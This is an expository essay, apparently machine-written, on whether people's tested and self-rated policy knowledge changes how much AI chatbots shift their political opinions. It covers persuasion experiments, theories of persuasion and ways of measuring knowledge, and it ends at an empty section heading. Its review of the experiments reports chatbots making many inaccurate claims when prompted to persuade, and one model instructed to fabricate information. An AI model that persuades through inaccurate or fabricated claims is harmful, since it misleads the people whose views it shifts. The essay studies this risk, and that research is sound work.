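# Tested and Self-Assessed Knowledge as Moderators of AI Persuasion

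## Tested knowledge, self-rated knowledge and AI persuasion

Conversations with AI chatbots can change people's opinions about public policy. Researchers have measured these shifts in tens of thousands of conversations and know a fair amount about which models and styles of argument produce the largest ones. They know much less about whether the shift depends on how well a person understands the policy, how well that person believes they understand it, or the difference between the two.

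Suppose a government proposes a carbon tax, a charge on fossil fuels in proportion to the carbon dioxide they release. Two voters, Anna and Ben, each rate their understanding of the proposal as 6 out of 7. When asked who pays the tax and what happens to the revenue, Anna explains that fuel suppliers pay it and pass most of the cost on to customers through higher prices, and that the government returns the revenue to households in equal payments. Ben says that factories pay the tax and that he doesn't know where the money goes.

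*Tested knowledge* is what a person gets right on questions or tasks that have a scoring key, such as Anna's correct answers. *Self-rated knowledge* is a person's own report of how much they know or understand, such as the 6 that Anna and Ben both picked. Ben's case is an example of *overestimation*, which is self-rated knowledge that exceeds tested knowledge once both are on a comparable scale. A rating of 6 out of 7 and a score of one right answer out of five are in different units, so one can't be subtracted from the other without a further step.

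A third voter, Carla, does as badly as Ben on the questions but rates her understanding at 2. Researchers who collect only ratings will group Ben with Anna, while those who give only a quiz will group him with Carla. With either design, researchers can't tell whether being confidently wrong has its own effect on how people respond to an argument, and they can infer little about what the other design would have found.

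A *moderator* is a characteristic on which the size of a treatment's effect depends. If a chatbot shifts opinions by 12 points among people who score badly on the quiz and by 7 among people who score well, tested knowledge moderates persuasion. Moderation concerns how far opinions move, not where they start. If Anna likes the carbon tax more than Ben does before anyone has argued with either of them, that difference is not moderation. A moderator also doesn't have to cause the difference in effect. People who score well on policy quizzes also tend to have more education and more interest in politics, and either could be the reason they move less.

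### How an AI persuasion experiment runs

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with adults in the United Kingdom, recruited through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 and wrote a few lines explaining their view. The software then randomly assigned participants either to a text conversation with a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, or to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The LLM was instructed to argue for a set position. Afterwards everyone answered the same opinion questions again.

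The *persuasive effect* is the treated group's average opinion after a persuasive conversation minus the control group's average opinion at the same point. If the treated group ends at 61 and the control group at 52, the effect is 9 percentage points. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the conversation, including things nobody measured, so only the conversation can systematically explain the difference.

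The control group is needed because people's answers can change even when nobody argues with them. Someone who marked 95 the first time will often mark a little less the second time. If researchers only subtracted each person's first answer from their second, they would count this change as persuasion when a chatbot argued against people's starting views. The control group's answers drift too, so comparing the two groups cancels out the drift. Researchers can still use the first answer to adjust for where people started, which makes the estimate more precise, and to look separately at people who began as opponents.

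Hackenburg and colleagues tested how persuasive 19 models were on 707 political positions, collecting 76,977 responses from 42,357 people. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Across the conditions they tested, the average persuasive effect was 9.4 points, and among people who initially disagreed it was 15.2. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people about 3 points more. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained.

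Hackenburg and colleagues mostly varied features of the AI. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed in the developer's post-training were 3.5 points apart in persuasive effect. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to, which in some conditions included their political knowledge and their confidence in their attitude, added only 0.43 points on average. The researchers take this small gain as support for theories in which different people respond to the same message in broadly similar ways. It is limited evidence about moderators, however, because one group could still be easier to persuade than another with any message, and an experiment on tailoring would not detect that.

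### Checkable claims and the people who hear them

The team also randomised the model's instructions on how to argue. In the basic prompt, they told it only to be as persuasive as it could. In others, they told it to use storytelling, appeal to the listener's moral values, or listen at length before arguing. The most effective was the "information prompt", an instruction to present facts and evidence. It produced an effect of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for the basic prompt.

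To see why, the researchers used GPT-4o to extract all 466,769 fact-checkable claims from the conversations and had professional fact-checkers validate a sample. Prompts that led models to make more claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. That figure comes from comparing prompts, which change more about a conversation than the number of claims, so it does not establish that adding one claim to an otherwise unchanged conversation would increase persuasion by 0.3 points.

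Accuracy often fell as the number of claims rose. Overall, 81 percent of claims were accurate, but for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o the share was 62 percent with the information prompt, against 78 percent with other prompts. GPT-4.5 showed similar drops. The inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making many claims quickly than the reason people were persuaded. When the team explicitly told one model to fabricate information, its accuracy fell but its persuasive effect did not increase.

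The role of information is less clear with newer models. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments in the United States with 19,145 participants and seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The topics were a 15-dollar minimum wage and lower in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. They compared the chatbots with a placebo, usually an unrelated video, and on immigration also with a real persuasive video of 30 to 60 seconds. On immigration, the chatbots raised the share of people who supported the policy by 20.3 percentage points on average, and the persuasive video raised it by 13.5. These changes in the share of supporters are not directly comparable with the *Science* figures, which are average movements along a scale. A chat also takes far more time than a one-minute video. In the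 November 2025 experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest estimated effect, 18.7 points, and Grok 4 had the smallest, 11.8.

Chen and colleagues reused the information prompt from the *Science* experiments and found no overall benefit. With GPT-5, the prompt cut the persuasive effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. It helped Claude and Grok, but those gains are much less certain than the loss for GPT. In the first experiment, in August 2025, each gain was under one point, and each of the estimates compared had a standard error of more than one point. The team also had a model score the conversations for ten persuasion strategies. Heavier use of sources and numbers was unrelated to opinion change, but suggesting concrete actions, such as calling a state representative, was strongly related to it. These are correlations, and a chatbot may well start suggesting actions once someone is already changing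 their mind.

Other evidence from 2026 suggests that information does matter to persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) limited a chatbot to the message length and typing speed of champion debaters. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its persuasive effect dropped by 4.2 points. Shorter messages contain less of everything, but the number of claims tracked persuasion more closely than the number of words did. These results probably conflict less with those of Chen and colleagues than they appear to, since Chen and colleagues tested an instruction to use information and scored how prominent evidence was, rather than counting claims. It seems safe to say that a high volume of factual claims often goes with large persuasive effects, and that telling a model to use facts does not reliably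 produce such effects.

One hypothesis is that people who know more about a policy are harder for a chatbot to persuade. Suppose the chatbot tells Anna and Ben that the carbon tax will cost the average household 900 pounds a year. Anna knows about the equal payments, so she can ask whether the figure is before or after them. Ben knows nothing he could check the figure against, so he may simply accept it. Because he rated his understanding at 6, he may not think there is anything to look up. But a person who knows more can also follow a good argument further, and might move more because of it. Anna's advantage is also limited, because a chatbot can make 25 claims in a few minutes and knowing how the revenue is used will help her with perhaps two of them.

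On average, listeners seem to be bad at spotting errors. In the experiments with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot as accurate claims were. These averages don't show whether people with high tested knowledge are better at spotting errors.

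*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type and found that opinions shifted more in those where participants reported learning more, with a correlation of 0.87. These reports were self-ratings, and the study did not check them with a quiz. A conversation could therefore raise self-rated knowledge while tested knowledge stayed the same or even fell, which is one reason to measure both before the conversation begins.

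### Knowledge of the policy, of AI and of persuasion

So far "knowledge" has meant *policy knowledge*, such as knowing who pays a carbon tax. This research also covers two other kinds, and a person can have any of the three without the others. *AI knowledge* is knowing how AI systems work, for example that whoever runs a chatbot can give it instructions the user never sees. *Persuasion knowledge*, a term from a 1994 article on consumer behaviour by Marian Friestad and Peter Wright, covers recognising that someone is trying to persuade you and knowing how to respond. Anna could be an expert on energy taxes and still take a chatbot for a neutral reference work, while Ben could know nothing about the tax and distrust the chatbot from its first message. Each kind of knowledge can be tested or self-rated, and a quiz about language models measures something different from a question about how familiar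 you are with AI.

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave participants some knowledge about AI and persuasion rather than measuring what they already knew. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, an LLM tried to shift participants' views on housing policy or on one of 15 other political questions. Some participants first read a short warning that LLMs can sound confident without being balanced, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. The warning reduced opinion change by 48 percent, though this was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Telling participants which side the model would argue had no detectable further effect, and their trust in generative AI in general hardly changed.

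The warning contained nothing about housing, so policy knowledge cannot explain the reduction. But the experiment does not show that people who already know a lot about AI are harder to persuade, because Orchinik and Rand compared people who had just read a warning with people who had not. Someone with years of general AI knowledge may not recall it during a conversation about zoning.

### Moderators of something other than persuasion

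The effect of a warning can have its own moderators. Suppose that without a warning, a chatbot moves both high and low scorers on a policy quiz by 8 points. With a warning, low scorers move by only 4 points and high scorers by 7. Tested knowledge then moderates the effect of the warning, but not persuasion without one. A report that "knowledge matters for AI persuasion" would be consistent with those numbers but would mislead most readers.

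In a comparison of AI with expert human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether 14 characteristics of the listener moderated AI's advantage. They found that two did, the listener's starting opinion and issue knowledge. Knowledge was measured before the conversation, and AI's advantage was 7.0 points at the lower end of the measure and 5.4 at the upper end. Because the advantage is AI's persuasive effect minus the human one, it could be smaller among knowledgeable people because AI moves them less or because humans move them more. The label "issue knowledge" could also describe either a quiz score or a self-rating, so the figures alone are not evidence about either.

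Whether knowledge moderates AI persuasion may also depend on the outcome measured. In their work on political action, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to sign real petitions, and in the second experiment a conversation raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The information prompt was among the strongest at changing opinions and the weakest at increasing signing. Opinion change was concentrated among people who did not already support the petition, while the effect on signing was concentrated among those who did. Prior support therefore moderated the two effects in opposite directions, and knowledge could do the same.

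## What theories of persuasion predict about knowledge and overconfidence

Psychologists and political scientists developed most theories of persuasion for speeches, advertisements and election campaigns, and these theories make different predictions about how knowledge affects persuasion. Some concern what people know and others what they think they know, but few cover both. It therefore takes some interpretation to apply them to Anna, who understands the carbon tax, Ben, who only thinks he does, and Carla, who knows she doesn't.

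### Receiving a message and accepting it

In the late 1960s the social psychologist William McGuire analysed persuasion as two steps. People must receive a message, which means noticing it and taking it in, and then accept it. The political scientist John Zaller built a theory of public opinion on these steps in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He acknowledged in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012) that the book's main ideas came from McGuire and other earlier researchers. The chance that a message changes someone's opinion is the chance that they receive it multiplied by the chance that they accept it after receiving it.

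Zaller's key variable is political awareness, meaning how closely a person follows politics and how much of it they understand. Researchers usually measure it with factual questions, so it is mostly tested knowledge. But it is knowledge of politics in general, and someone who follows every election closely may not know who pays a carbon tax.

People who are more politically aware hear more messages but are pickier about which ones they believe. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose awareness, *a*, runs from 0 to 1, the chance of reception is 0.2 + 0.7*a*, and the chance of acceptance is 0.8 − 0.6*a*.

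| Awareness | Reception | Acceptance | Chance of opinion change | Chance if reception is 0.95 for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

In the fourth column, moderately aware people move most, because the least aware would believe the message but seldom hear it, and the most aware hear it but usually reject it. Who moves most depends on how hard the message is to miss. According to Wikisum's *Zaller*, an unsigned summary of the 1992 book, the least aware are the most open to influence when messages are very intense, as in a presidential election, and the moderately aware are when messages are moderately intense.

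A chatbot experiment is an extreme case of an intense message. Researchers pay participants to read and reply to the chatbot's messages, so nearly everyone receives them. In the last column, reception is 0.95 for all three people, and the hump becomes a steady decline. Expecting a hump in a chatbot experiment because one appeared in campaign data would therefore misapply the model.

But reception also includes understanding, which paying attention doesn't guarantee. Visser, Holbrook and Krosnick, in *Knowledge and Attitudes*, review evidence that prior knowledge of a topic helps people extract the main points of a new message and remember them. When a chatbot makes 25 claims in a few minutes, Anna may be able to follow them while Carla can't. With the acceptance line above, however, the hump returns only if people at the top of the awareness scale take in more than 1.75 times as much as people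 at the bottom. That seems like a large gap for a conversation in which anyone can ask the chatbot to explain.

A bigger doubt is whether the reason acceptance falls with awareness applies to chatbots. In Zaller's theory, people resist arguments that conflict with their political leanings only if they have the "contextual information" to see the conflict (quoted in Masaryk University's *Zaller's RAS Model*). An aware conservative rejects the carbon tax because she knows which politicians want it, even if she knows nothing about household payments. A chatbot usually has no party, and on an obscure policy even very aware people may not know which position fits their politics. Under the theory, they would then have no reason to resist, and the decline in the last column should flatten out. The decline should also disappear when the chatbot argues for something that suits the listener's politics.

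The acceptance part of the model has not always held in real campaigns. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, used interviews with 3,609 Canadian voters during the 1988 election, which the parties fought mainly over free trade with the United States. As Zaller predicted, more aware voters were more likely to receive the parties' messages. In the most aware third, 65 percent knew where the parties stood, compared with 30 percent in the least aware third. But among people who had received the messages, those with high awareness were no better at matching their opinion to their political leanings. Among voters whose leanings went against the free trade agreement, the estimated probability of supporting it fell over the campaign by 0.66 at the lowest awareness and by 0.55 at the highest.

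This was a survey with different respondents each day, so it can't isolate the effect of a message. The awareness index also combined factual questions with respondents' ratings of their own knowledge of leaders and candidates, so the result reflects both tested and self-rated knowledge. I wouldn't be surprised if many older findings about "awareness" do too.

### Knowledge as material for arguing back

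Zaller's aware listener resists by recognising which side a message comes from. Social psychologists usually say instead that knowledgeable listeners resist by arguing back, using their *working knowledge*, the information about a subject that a person can call to mind when they need it. Wood, Rhodes and Biek wrote about its role in resistance in 1995, as did Biek, Wood and Chaiken in *Working Knowledge, Cognitive Processing, and Attitudes* (1996). For example, Anna can question the chatbot's figure of 900 pounds per household because she knows about the equal payments. Carla has no such knowledge to argue with, however suspicious she feels.

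On this account, a missing party label makes no difference, because Anna's objection is about the revenue, not the politicians. An experiment with an obscure, unlabelled policy could therefore distinguish between the two explanations. If people who score well on a quiz about that policy still change their views less, counterarguing is the more likely reason.

Working knowledge differs somewhat from tested knowledge. Researchers often measure working knowledge by asking people to list what they know and counting the entries, so false entries count too unless someone checks the list. False beliefs can also supply counterarguments. Ben mistakenly thinks that factories pay the carbon tax, so he may dismiss the 900-pound figure because he believes households pay nothing. He would then resist as firmly as Anna, although her reason is better.

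People also don't always use what they know. Visser and colleagues describe knowledge as an enabler that often has no effect without motivation. In research they review, people who knew more about an issue were more likely to see balanced news coverage as biased against their side, regardless of how important the issue was to them. But when people chose which information about political candidates to read, their choices depended on how important the issue was to them, not on how much they knew about it. Arguing with a chatbot probably takes both knowledge and motivation.

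The importance people attach to an issue is also a serious confounder. Visser and colleagues report that people who care more about an issue can recall more about it and consider themselves better informed. If people who rate their own knowledge highly turn out to be hard to persuade, the whole reason could be that they care about the issue.

### When people scrutinise arguments

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's 1986 *elaboration likelihood model* is a theory of when people think hard about a message. Elaboration means thinking through the arguments and relating them to what one already knows. When people are motivated and able to do this, the quality of the arguments largely determines how much their attitudes change. Otherwise they rely more on cues that take little thought, such as how expert the source seems or how many arguments it offers. Knowledge of the topic helps make people able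 to elaborate. Their motivation can come from a personal stake in the issue or from need for cognition, a tendency to engage in and enjoy effortful thinking.

The model therefore predicts that knowledge can make people easier or harder to persuade, depending on the quality of the argument. A sound argument should persuade Anna more than Carla, because Anna can see why it is sound, and a poor argument should persuade her less. Chatbots produce both kinds, so the two effects can cancel out if a study averages over all its conversations. The researchers may then find no moderation even though knowledge affected how people responded to nearly every message. To test the prediction, they would have to vary argument quality or at least score it.

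Scrutiny can also be one-sided. The dissertation *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion* tested the idea that a personal stake leads to unbiased scrutiny only among people who know very little about the topic, and its two experiments gave that idea some support. People who already know a good deal have views to defend, and they can use their knowledge to find fault with arguments they dislike.

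How committed people are to a position may matter separately from how much they know. *Attitude Strength and Resistance Processes* (1995) found that more committed people tended to judge evidence more selectively and hold more polarised attitudes. By contrast, people whose attitude was closely linked to their self-concept, values and knowledge tended to seek more information and think it through less selectively. These are associations, and neither measure is a self-rating of policy knowledge, but they are a reason not to treat a firm opinion as a sign that someone is well informed.

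### How overestimation could protect

Bayesian models give the simplest argument that overconfident people are harder to persuade. In the version that Coppock (2019) describes in a draft of *Persuasion in Parallel*, a person starts with a best guess and some uncertainty about it, and the message supplies another estimate with its own uncertainty. The person's new view is an average of the two, weighted by *precision*, which is one divided by the variance. The more precise someone thinks their starting belief is, the less they move:

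shift = gap × message precision ÷ (message precision + prior precision)

Suppose the message points to a position 40 points from where Ben and Carla both start, and both give the message a precision of 1. Carla knows that she is largely guessing, so she gives her own belief a precision of 1 as well and moves 40 × 1/2, or 20 points. Ben's information is no better than Carla's, but he overrates it and gives his belief a precision of 3, so he moves 40 × 1/4, or 10 points. Ben's overestimation halves the persuasive effect, and it would do so even if the chatbot were right and he badly needed correcting.

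Anna also gives her belief a precision of 3, and although she has better grounds for it, she too moves 10 points. The formula contains only the precision that people assign to their beliefs, so justified and unjustified confidence have the same effect. Tested knowledge can still matter if it changes how people judge the message. If Anna notices that the 900-pound figure leaves out the payments to households and gives the message a precision of only 0.5, she moves about 6 points.

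Differences in starting opinions can hide the effect of overconfidence. If Ben's confidence goes along with a more extreme view, so that the message is 80 points away from him, he moves 20 points despite his high prior precision. Carla moves just as far from 40 points away. Researchers who ignored where people started would conclude that overconfidence makes no difference.

The example depends on strong assumptions. It treats support for a policy as an estimate of a quantity, although people may support a tax for reasons that facts can't settle. It also assumes that everyone reads the message as evidence for the same position. Coppock points out that Bayesian reasoning in general allows any starting belief and any interpretation of evidence, so it is compatible with every pattern of opinion change. He describes climate sceptics who put the probability of climate change at 1 percent and think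 scientists would report warming almost regardless of the truth. A report of warming raises their estimate to only 1.01 percent because they distrust the source. Someone who distrusts chatbots could resist one in the same way without feeling well informed about carbon taxes.

Ottati, Price and colleagues (2015) argue in *When self-perceptions of expertise increase closed-minded cognition* that social norms entitle experts to be dogmatic, so people who feel like experts allow themselves to be more closed-minded. This effect, which they call *earned dogmatism*, might make such people resist persuasion. In one of their experiments, which Business Insider describes in *There's a surprising danger to becoming an expert in your field*, 50 people took either an easy or a difficult test of general knowledge. Ottati said in an interview broadcast by WVAS (2015) that success on such a test makes people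 temporarily feel like experts. The people who had succeeded then responded in a more closed-minded way than those who had failed. Varying the test's difficulty changes how knowledgeable people feel without teaching them anything about the subject, so the finding concerns self-rated knowledge.

The replication record is mixed. Robert Calin-Jageman repeated several of the experiments and reported in 2018 that the effect appeared with some ways of manipulating expertise but not others. Closed-mindedness is also not quite the same as resistance to persuasion, since people who seem unwilling to listen may still change their minds when they hear an argument. The evidence on tested knowledge is also inconclusive. In *Political Expertise and Open-Minded Cognition*, Ottati, Wilson and colleagues (2018) say that earlier research is mixed on whether politically knowledgeable people are more open-minded.

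### How overestimation could expose

The opposite prediction is also plausible. Ben may see little reason to check the chatbot's figures, while Carla, who knows she doesn't understand the subject well, may ask for a source or wait to agree until she has looked the figures up. In Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model, a close relative of the elaboration likelihood model, people think about a question until they are as confident as they want to be, so someone who begins with plenty of confidence can stop early.

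Familiarity with a term could also lead people to overrate a message. Suppose the chatbot says that a "border adjustment" will protect domestic industry, and Ben thinks the claim is right partly because he has heard the phrase before. In the Bayesian formula, he now overrates the precision of the message as well as that of his own belief. If he sets both at 3, he moves 40 × 3/6, or 20 points, and loses the protection he got from overconfidence. The formula alone does not show whether overestimation protects people or exposes them, because that depends on which of the two precisions they overrate more.

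Talking to a chatbot might also make people overestimate their knowledge more. *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert economist opinion* (2020) cites work by Sloman and Rabb in which people rated their own understanding of a phenomenon higher after being told that experts fully understood it. People seem to confuse other people's knowledge with their own. A fluent explanation from a chatbot could have a similar effect on Ben, though Sloman and Rabb's result doesn't show that this would make him easier to persuade. The 2020 paper's main finding, as its title indicates, is that people who felt ignorant became more receptive, which suggests that overestimating his knowledge might make Ben harder to persuade. Experiments that change how much people feel they know before trying to persuade them test this more directly, and research on false news bears on whether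 overconfident people check less.

The exposure argument probably applies best to claims that fit what a person already half believes. Ben is unlikely to accept a claim without question if it flatly contradicts him. The same overestimation could make him easy for a chatbot to persuade that factories should pay more, but hard to persuade that households bear the cost.

### Similar effects for everyone

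The political scientist Alexander Coppock doubts that such differences between listeners matter much. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), he argues that people on both sides of politics start from very different opinions but respond to information by changing their views in the same direction and by about the same amount. In his earlier dissertation (2016), which covered 20 experiments, he found no group, whether defined by demographics or by prior attitudes, that moved away from the information.

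One of his examples comes close to comparing people by knowledge. Coppock and two colleagues had people read a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul that argued for a 14.5 percent flat tax. One sample was about 1,000 ordinary Americans from an online work platform, and the other was policy professionals, including congressional staff, journalists and lawyers. In both samples, Democrats and Republicans moved towards the flat tax by between half a point and one point on a seven-point scale. The professionals presumably knew far more about tax policy, but their views still shifted. However, neither sample took a knowledge quiz, and the two differed in many other ways, so the result is only suggestive evidence about tested knowledge and no evidence about self-ratings.

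"About the same amount" also allows for some difference between groups. Coppock accepts that large experiments can detect differences, such as an effect of 3 percentage points for Democrats and 5 for Republicans, but he considers them rarely significant in political terms. That is reasonable when effects are small, but chatbots have larger ones. If two equally large groups differed in the same ratio around the 9.4-point average that Hackenburg and colleagues found, one would move about 7 points and the other about 12, a difference many people would consider worth knowing about.

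Coppock also warns that a moderator may only be correlated with an unmeasured cause, and this warning applies to every prediction in the table below. The last column compares Ben with Anna, who has the same self-rating, and Carla, who has the same test score, assuming that all three start equally far from the chatbot's position.

| Account | Higher tested knowledge | Higher self-rated knowledge | The gap: Ben compared with Anna and Carla |
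|---|---|---|---|
| Reception and acceptance, when everyone receives the message | Smaller effect if people can tell that the message conflicts with their politics | No prediction | Ben moves as far as Carla and further than Anna, if Anna is also more politically aware |
| Working knowledge | Smaller effect if people are motivated to argue back | No direct prediction | Ben moves as far as Carla and further than Anna, unless his false beliefs supply counterarguments |
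| Elaboration likelihood | Smaller effect for weak arguments, larger for strong ones | Depends on whether feeling informed reduces scrutiny | Argument quality affects Ben less than Anna |
| Bayesian listener who overrates the prior belief | Smaller effect only if it raises confidence or exposes flaws in the message | Smaller effect | Ben moves less than Carla and as little as Anna, if all three trust the message equally |
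| Earned dogmatism, extended to persuasion | No direct prediction | Smaller effect | Ben moves less than Carla and about as little as Anna |
| Feeling informed reduces checking | Smaller effect for flawed claims | Larger effect, especially for familiar claims | Ben moves furthest |
| Parallel persuasion | Little difference | Little difference | All three move by about the same amount |

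## Measuring policy knowledge with quiz questions

Researchers usually test knowledge with a *knowledge battery*, a set of factual questions whose answers they combine into one score. A battery is quick to give, but the score depends heavily on which facts the researchers ask about and how they treat people who don't answer. It also depends on whether participants answer from memory or use a search engine or chatbot.

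### The standard five questions

Political scientists often use five questions about American national politics that Delli Carpini and Keeter (1993) recommended in *Measuring Political Knowledge*:

1. What job does (name of the current vice president) hold?
2. Who decides whether a law is constitutional: the president, Congress or the Supreme Court?
3. How large a majority do the Senate and House need to override a presidential veto?
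4. Which party had the most members in the House before the last election?
5. Which party is more conservative at the national level?

Each right answer earns a point, so scores run from 0 to 5.

Delli Carpini and Keeter began with 42 questions, which they put to 610 Americans by telephone in 1989. They then combined the best civics questions with others from the National Election Study, a long-running academic survey of American voters. They judged each question partly by its difficulty (the share of people who got it right) and partly by how well it separated people who knew a lot from people who knew little. They measured this separation by correlating correct answers to the question with scores on all the others. In the 1989 survey, about half of respondents correctly answered each of two questions, one on arms control and one on the effect of high tariffs on trade. But the correlation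 was 0.54 for arms control and 0.34 for tariffs, so the tariff question was a weaker indicator of what else a person knew.

The final five questions deliberately vary in difficulty, because a set of equally hard questions separates people well only around one level of knowledge. In the 1990–91 data, 84 percent of respondents could say what job Dan Quayle held, while 37 percent knew that overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority.

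Some evidence suggests that a quiz this short reflects how people use facts in conversation. Delli Carpini and Keeter invited 21 people who had answered a similar four-question quiz to two-hour group discussions of political issues and counted the facts each person used. Quiz scores had a correlation of 0.51 with that count and predicted it better than education, income or interest in politics did. This is encouraging for a field that studies conversations, but 21 people is a very small sample.

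### Why a general score can miss the policy

None of the five questions is about a particular policy. *The Question(s) of Political Knowledge* (Barabas, Jerit and colleagues, 2014) sorted 335 questions from 31 American surveys by whether they concerned a policy or the institutions and people of government, and by whether the answer had become true within the previous 100 days. The last column of the table gives its estimate of how much more likely a college graduate was to answer correctly than someone with only a high school diploma.

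| Type of question | Example | Education gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| General, established | Who is the prime minister of Great Britain? | 27 |
| General, recent | Which cabinet post has Obama just offered Hillary Clinton? | 25 |
| Policy, established | Are children born in the US to illegal immigrants automatically citizens? | 12 |
| Policy, recent | Does Bush's new Iraq strategy raise or lower troop numbers? | 7 |

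General questions are much more strongly tied to schooling than policy questions are, so a policy quiz reduces but doesn't remove the risk of mistaking an effect of education for one of knowledge. Measuring how closely people follow the news can't replace a policy quiz. Barabas and colleagues found that heavy media coverage went with far more correct answers to recent questions about people and institutions, but they found no such increase for recent policy questions.

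*Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (Gilens, 2001) used surveys and randomised experiments to show that many Americans held views they would not otherwise have held because they did not know specific policy facts, such as whether crime was rising or how much of the federal budget went on foreign aid. General knowledge scores did not adequately capture this effect. Policy facts made the most difference to people with high general knowledge, who seemed better able to use new information in their judgments. General and policy-specific knowledge could therefore moderate persuasion in opposite directions. For example, a person who understands politics well but has never heard of the carbon tax may be unusually responsive to a chatbot that explains it.

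Delli Carpini and Keeter found that people who know one part of national politics usually know the others. When they grouped their questions into five areas, the correlations between areas ranged from 0.52 to 0.94. That is a fair argument for using a general battery of questions when the topic is national politics as a whole. But they warned that this pattern might not hold for narrow subjects such as tax codes. Many of the policies that chatbots argue about in experiments are at least as narrow.

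Writing a new quiz for each policy is a lot of work, especially with hundreds of policies, and the results are hard to compare. A score of three out of five may represent very different amounts of knowledge on the carbon tax and on housing. Even so, I think a mediocre carbon tax quiz is better than an excellent civics quiz for studying whether Anna resists the chatbot because she understands the carbon tax.

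### Guesses and "don't know"

Suppose a quiz asks what happens to the carbon tax revenue and offers four options: equal payments to households, public transport, lower income taxes, or grants to companies. Someone who picks at random has a one in four chance of being right. Many quizzes reduce guessing by offering "don't know" as an answer or by telling people that it's fine not to know. Delli Carpini and Keeter recommend telling people this when introducing the quiz. Some test specialists prefer to tell everyone to guess, so that bold people don't gain an advantage over cautious ones. Delli Carpini and Keeter considered this advice but decided that random guesses were the bigger problem.

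Political scientists still disagree about whether quiz questions should offer "don't know" as an answer. Jeffery Mondak argued in 2001 that offering it hides what cautious people know and makes scores depend partly on willingness to guess. Robert Luskin and John Bullock replied in 2011 that people who choose it mostly do lack the knowledge. Women choose "don't know" more often than men do, which may explain some of the measured gender gap in political knowledge. Caution could also distort a persuasion study. If cautious people score lower on the quiz and are also more easily persuaded by a chatbot, the effect of their caution will look like an effect of ignorance.

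The usual correction for guessing uses wrong answers to estimate how many right answers were luck. On a four-option question, random guessing produces three wrong answers for every right one, so the scorer takes off one point for every three wrong answers:

corrected score = right answers − wrong answers ÷ (number of options − 1)

Three hypothetical voters take a quiz of twelve such questions, and each knows four of the answers. Carla says "don't know" to the other eight. Dev guesses all eight at random and can expect to get two right and six wrong. Ben answers all eight confidently from false beliefs and gets them all wrong.

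| Person | Right | Wrong | Don't know | Uncorrected score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Dev | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Ben | 4 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 1.3 |

The correction works for Dev, at least on average, and doesn't change Carla's score. Ben loses nearly three points for lucky guesses he never made. One could defend that as a penalty for being misinformed, but then the score no longer measures only how much people know. The formula subtracts too little from someone who can rule out two options and guesses between the remaining two, because that person guesses right more often than someone choosing at random from all the options.

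If everyone answers every question, the correction doesn't change anyone's rank. It only stretches the scale, including the random part of the score, so researchers who require an answer to every question can skip it. Those who allow "don't know" must decide whether Carla and Ben should get the same score, as they do under the usual rule of one point per right answer.

Survey questions differ greatly in how often people give a wrong answer rather than none. In the 1990–91 survey, 43 percent knew that the first ten amendments to the US constitution are called the Bill of Rights, 50 percent said they didn't know or gave no answer, and only 6 percent gave a wrong answer. Asked how long a senator's term lasts, 25 percent were right and 49 percent were wrong. Someone who scores zero on the first question therefore usually has no answer, while someone who scores zero on the second usually has a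 false one. Lee and Matsuo (2017) argue in *Decomposing political knowledge* that researchers need people's confidence in each answer to tell the misinformed from the uninformed.

### What item response theory adds

A simple total treats every question as equally informative. *Item response theory* instead models the chance that a particular person gets a particular question right. In a common version,

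chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the person's knowledge, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates people. Someone whose knowledge equals the difficulty has an even chance of being right. The larger *a* is, the faster that chance rises as knowledge increases.

Delli Carpini and Keeter approximated these curves with ordinary logistic regression, measuring knowledge by the score on the other questions. Their estimates imply the following chances of a right answer at different numbers of standard deviations from the average score.

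| Question | Two below | One below | Average | One above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vice president's job | 14% | 66% | 96% | Over 99% |
| Majority to override a veto | 2% | 8% | 31% | 70% |

The vice president question can separate people who know almost nothing from people who know a little, but it cannot tell an average person from an expert. The veto question works well around and above the average. A model of this kind therefore shows where on the scale a battery measures precisely. If a carbon tax quiz contains only hard questions, Carla and someone who knows twice as much may both score zero, and the researchers cannot find out whether the two respond differently to a chatbot.

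Extended versions of the model add a floor, so that the chance of a right answer to a four-option question never falls below about 25 percent. Item response theory can also put people who answered different questions on one scale, but this requires some overlap, such as people who answered both sets, and a single kind of knowledge underlying all the answers. The second condition may well not hold for quizzes on a carbon tax and on school admissions.

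### How reliable short batteries are

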